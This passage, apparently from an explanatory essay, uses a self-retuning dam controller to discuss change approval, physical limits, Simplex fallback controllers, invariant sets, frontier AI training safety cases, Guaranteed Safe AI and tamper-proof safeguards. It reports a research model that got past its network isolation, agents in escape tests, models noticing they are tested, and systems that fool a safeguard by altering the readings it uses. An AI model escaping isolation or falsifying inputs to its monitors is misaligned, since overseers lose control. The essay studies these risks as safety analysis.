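2. The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test each new version and release it, and what results count as a pass.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

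The dam's owner could write a similar plan for the controller that retunes itself. Suppose the plan allows the controller to start releases at any level between 99.5 and 100 metres and to release at most 660 cubic metres a second. Each retuning in the earlier example lowered the starting level by 0.3 metres and raised the largest release by 5 per cent. The first retuning, to 99.7 metres and 630 cubic metres a second, would be within the plan. The second, to 99.4 metres and about 662 cubic metres a second, would be outside both limits, so the owner would have to apply again.

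The town only needs to check that the siren and the banks are adequate for the worst permitted rule, which starts at 99.5 and releases 660, so it doesn't need to predict which rule the controller will follow in ten years. The two-gate rule for self-modifying learners uses the same idea, since people choose the permitted family of rules before the learner changes.

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar principle to the systems it classes as high-risk, which need a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after a system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment do not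 count as substantial.

The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops by eliminating, or reducing as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would apply to a hiring program that trains on its own past rejections. It's less clear that it would apply to a controller whose unbiased and correct releases silt up a river.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. EASA has proposed separate specifications for aviation, which it describes as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

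Approval in advance requires somebody to describe the changes in terms that others can test. This is easy for two numbers and feasible for a program that reads scans. But if a plan allowed an AI agent to "write any tool that helps with its work", nobody could check the worst case it permits, so reviewers would not know what they were approving. An approved range can also become unsafe while the system stays within it. If silt reduces the channel's capacity to 640, a release of 660 will exceed that capacity but still comply with the plan.

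### Limiting what the system can do

The dam's owner can avoid some of these difficulties by making the danger physically impossible. Suppose all the water that the controller can release has to pass through a single opening in the concrete, with an area of 50 square metres. The flow through a submerged opening is roughly

> Q = 0.6 × A × √(2gH)

where A is the area, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and H is the height of the water above the centre of the opening. If the opening is at 80 metres and the lake at 100, H is 20 and the largest flow is about 594 cubic metres a second. If the top of the dam is at 107 metres, even a completely full lake would push only about 690 through the opening, still less than the 800 that the channel can carry. (Floodwater would also be pouring over the emergency spillway by then, but the controller has no influence over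 that.)

This limit holds whether the controller retunes itself, trains a successor or breaks down. It fails if the controller can release water any other way, since a second controller with its own outlet could double the flow. It also limits only the flow, so the controller could still open the gate while children are in the riverbed, or keep it shut until the lake overflows.

A more flexible arrangement uses two controllers. A complex one runs the gate most of the time, and a simple one that engineers have verified takes over when the lake gets close to a dangerous level. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. It lets engineers upgrade control software while the machine is running, because the simple controller can take over if the new software is faulty.

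Engineers use an *invariant set* to decide when the simple controller should take over. This is a set of states that the system cannot leave through any permitted action, as long as its surroundings stay within stated limits.

Suppose the lake has to stay between 90 metres, the height of the town's drinking-water intake, and 102, where the emergency spillway begins. The lake covers 3.6 square kilometres, so an extra 1,000 cubic metres a second raises it by 1 metre in an hour. If h is the level now, I the inflow and R the release, the level an hour later is

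> h + (I − R) / 1000

Suppose the inflow is at most 500. The open gate releases at least 600 when the lake is near 102 and at most 600 when it is near 90.

If the complex controller may do anything, the range from 90 to 102 metres is not invariant. With the lake at 101.9, the controller could keep the gate shut, and the level could reach 102.4 within the hour. Now suppose the simple controller checks the level every hour. It opens the gate fully if the level is above 101.5 metres, shuts it if the level is below 90.6, and otherwise leaves the complex controller in charge.

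1. Between 90.6 and 101.5, the lake can rise by at most 0.5 metres in an hour and fall by at most 0.6. It therefore stays between 90 and 102.
2. Above 101.5, at least 600 flows out and at most 500 flows in, so the level falls by at least 0.1.
3. Below 90.6, nothing flows out, so the level can't fall, and it can rise by at most 0.5.

If the lake's level starts anywhere in the range, it will still be in the range an hour later, and therefore after any number of hours. The proof doesn't require predicting what the complex controller will do, so it holds even if that controller rewrites itself every night.

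It does require a forecast of the river. If the inflow reaches 1,600, as in the dam's design flood, the lake will rise by about a metre an hour even with the gate fully open. The proof also covers only the lake's level. To protect people in the riverbed, the owner could add an interlock that keeps the gate shut until the siren has sounded for ten minutes. Like any delay, this would use up some of the margin, because the lake could rise by another 8 centimetres in that time. The simple controller would therefore have to act at 101.4 instead of 101.5.

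Some AI agents have a quantity that can be measured and limited, like the water level in a dam. If a company gives an agent access to a separate account with £1,000 and no overdraft, the agent can't spend more than £1,000 from it, however the agent changes. But if the agent can also open accounts or sign contracts, the company can lose more than that, just as a second outlet defeats the limit on the dam. For an agent that writes emails, nobody can measure how close it is to revealing a secret, and a second controller can't take back an email that has been sent.

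### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies have begun to review changes too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. That definition fits a finished model better than one in training, which changes at every step. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counts training as development.

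OpenAI took up this idea after the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a future goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of ability.

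OpenAI's guidelines for safe frontier AI training contain several measures that would be familiar in a chemical plant. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should review the safety case, that each should be able to veto the run, and that their performance reviews should take account of it. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects. This tracing would help with successors, which can inherit traits through data that look harmless.

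The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if that rate reaches a set level. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI extended the reviews in November, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release.

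Repeating the argument at each stage is clearly better than making it only once. But the managers with the vetoes work for the company that wants the model, so Leveson's complaint that safety assessors are under pressure not to find anything serious applies to them too. Including safety in their performance reviews may help, but that depends on who writes the reviews.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed a rule for the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what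 people can understand.

The proposal would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A successor could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next limit, so OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

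### Guaranteed Safe AI

Safety cases of this kind rest mostly on tests and monitoring. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider these insufficient for very capable systems. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's protections within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months. They also doubt that good test results will stay valid. A driverless car might complete a million safe miles and then become less safe because other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

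They propose to extend the kind of proof that worked for the lake. A *guaranteed safe* system has three components.

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the dam, it is the formula for the lake's level, with the limits on inflow and release.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Here, the lake must stay between 90 and 102 metres.
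- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it won't. For the dam, this is the argument in three cases.

People don't need to understand how the AI works, since the proof can be about its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the dangers where it can't be exact. If people could build such a model, it would protect both independence and constancy, because it would have to include the silt, the new houses and the fence.

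The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of a world so complex and chaotic. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

They first say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If the model of the lake has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each hour, the guarantee is about 99 per cent for a year and only about 65 per cent for fifty years.

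They also argue that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow. An AI system might predict the results of one harmful plan very well even if nobody could model every harmful plan, just as a burglar needs to know only one way into a house while the owner has to know all of them. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't read or check.

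Finally, they reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is true, and writing the assumptions down is valuable, but some strategies rely on far fewer assumptions than others. The opening in the dam depends on the strength of the concrete and the physics of flowing water, which engineers understand very well.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything people might do, rather than predict exactly what they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe in every case. At the dam, this means assuming that somebody may be in the riverbed at any time, so a siren has to sound before every release. For a chatbot, the approach could be unworkable. Almost any useful answer could lead to harm if the model allows for everything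 a reader might do with it, so the verifier would reject nearly every useful answer.

The specification raises a similar problem. Engineers routinely write specifications for robots and medical devices, such as a rule that a robot must not collide with anything. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the reader, and people disagree about borderline cases. The programme therefore seems most promising for systems with a narrow task and measurable effects, which are also the easiest to make safe by other means.

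### Keeping the safeguard out of reach

All these methods fail if the system can change whatever approves or limits it, whether that is a review team, a hash check, a test in a change plan or a simple controller. A controller that can edit the stored hash is no longer effectively frozen, and one that can raise the override's threshold from 101.5 to 103 can let the lake overflow.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can rewrite later. The company has also built a stop control that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, can halt a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is in the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each research project providing its own off switch. This is a good place for it, because the model can't act without producing output, and all its output has to pass through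 those computers. But the control would not stop a copy that the model managed to run on somebody else's computers.

It's hard to know in advance what a capable system can reach. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get past its network isolation, which was supposed to be outside its control, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research separately found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards.

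Tests in which agents try to escape are much better evidence than a diagram that shows the safeguard in a separate box. But they show only that the agents tested could not get out, or that people have closed the escape routes those agents found. A more capable successor may find another, so engineers have to repeat the test for each generation.

A system can also defeat a safeguard without touching it, by changing the information that the safeguard uses. At the dam, the simple controller will keep the gate shut if the complex one can make the gauge read 95 metres. At Equilon, six people died because sensors gave a misleading reading without any deliberate interference. The override therefore needs its own gauge, and a review team needs some evidence that doesn't come from the system under review.

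A safeguard also depends on who maintains it. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If models from the same family as the system write the code for its stop control, the control will no longer be entirely outside what the system can change, even if it runs on separate computers.

A safeguard isn't adequate just because the system can't influence it. The bypass pipe at Flixborough could not influence anyone, but 28 people died because nobody had properly reviewed the change. A safeguard also has to act in time. Under the rules that OpenAI described in August, an alert could take up to 30 minutes to reach its staff, who then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. The dam's override can wait an hour between checks because the lake can rise by only half a metre in that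 time. An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 in an hour, and nobody has worked out how much damage those actions could do.
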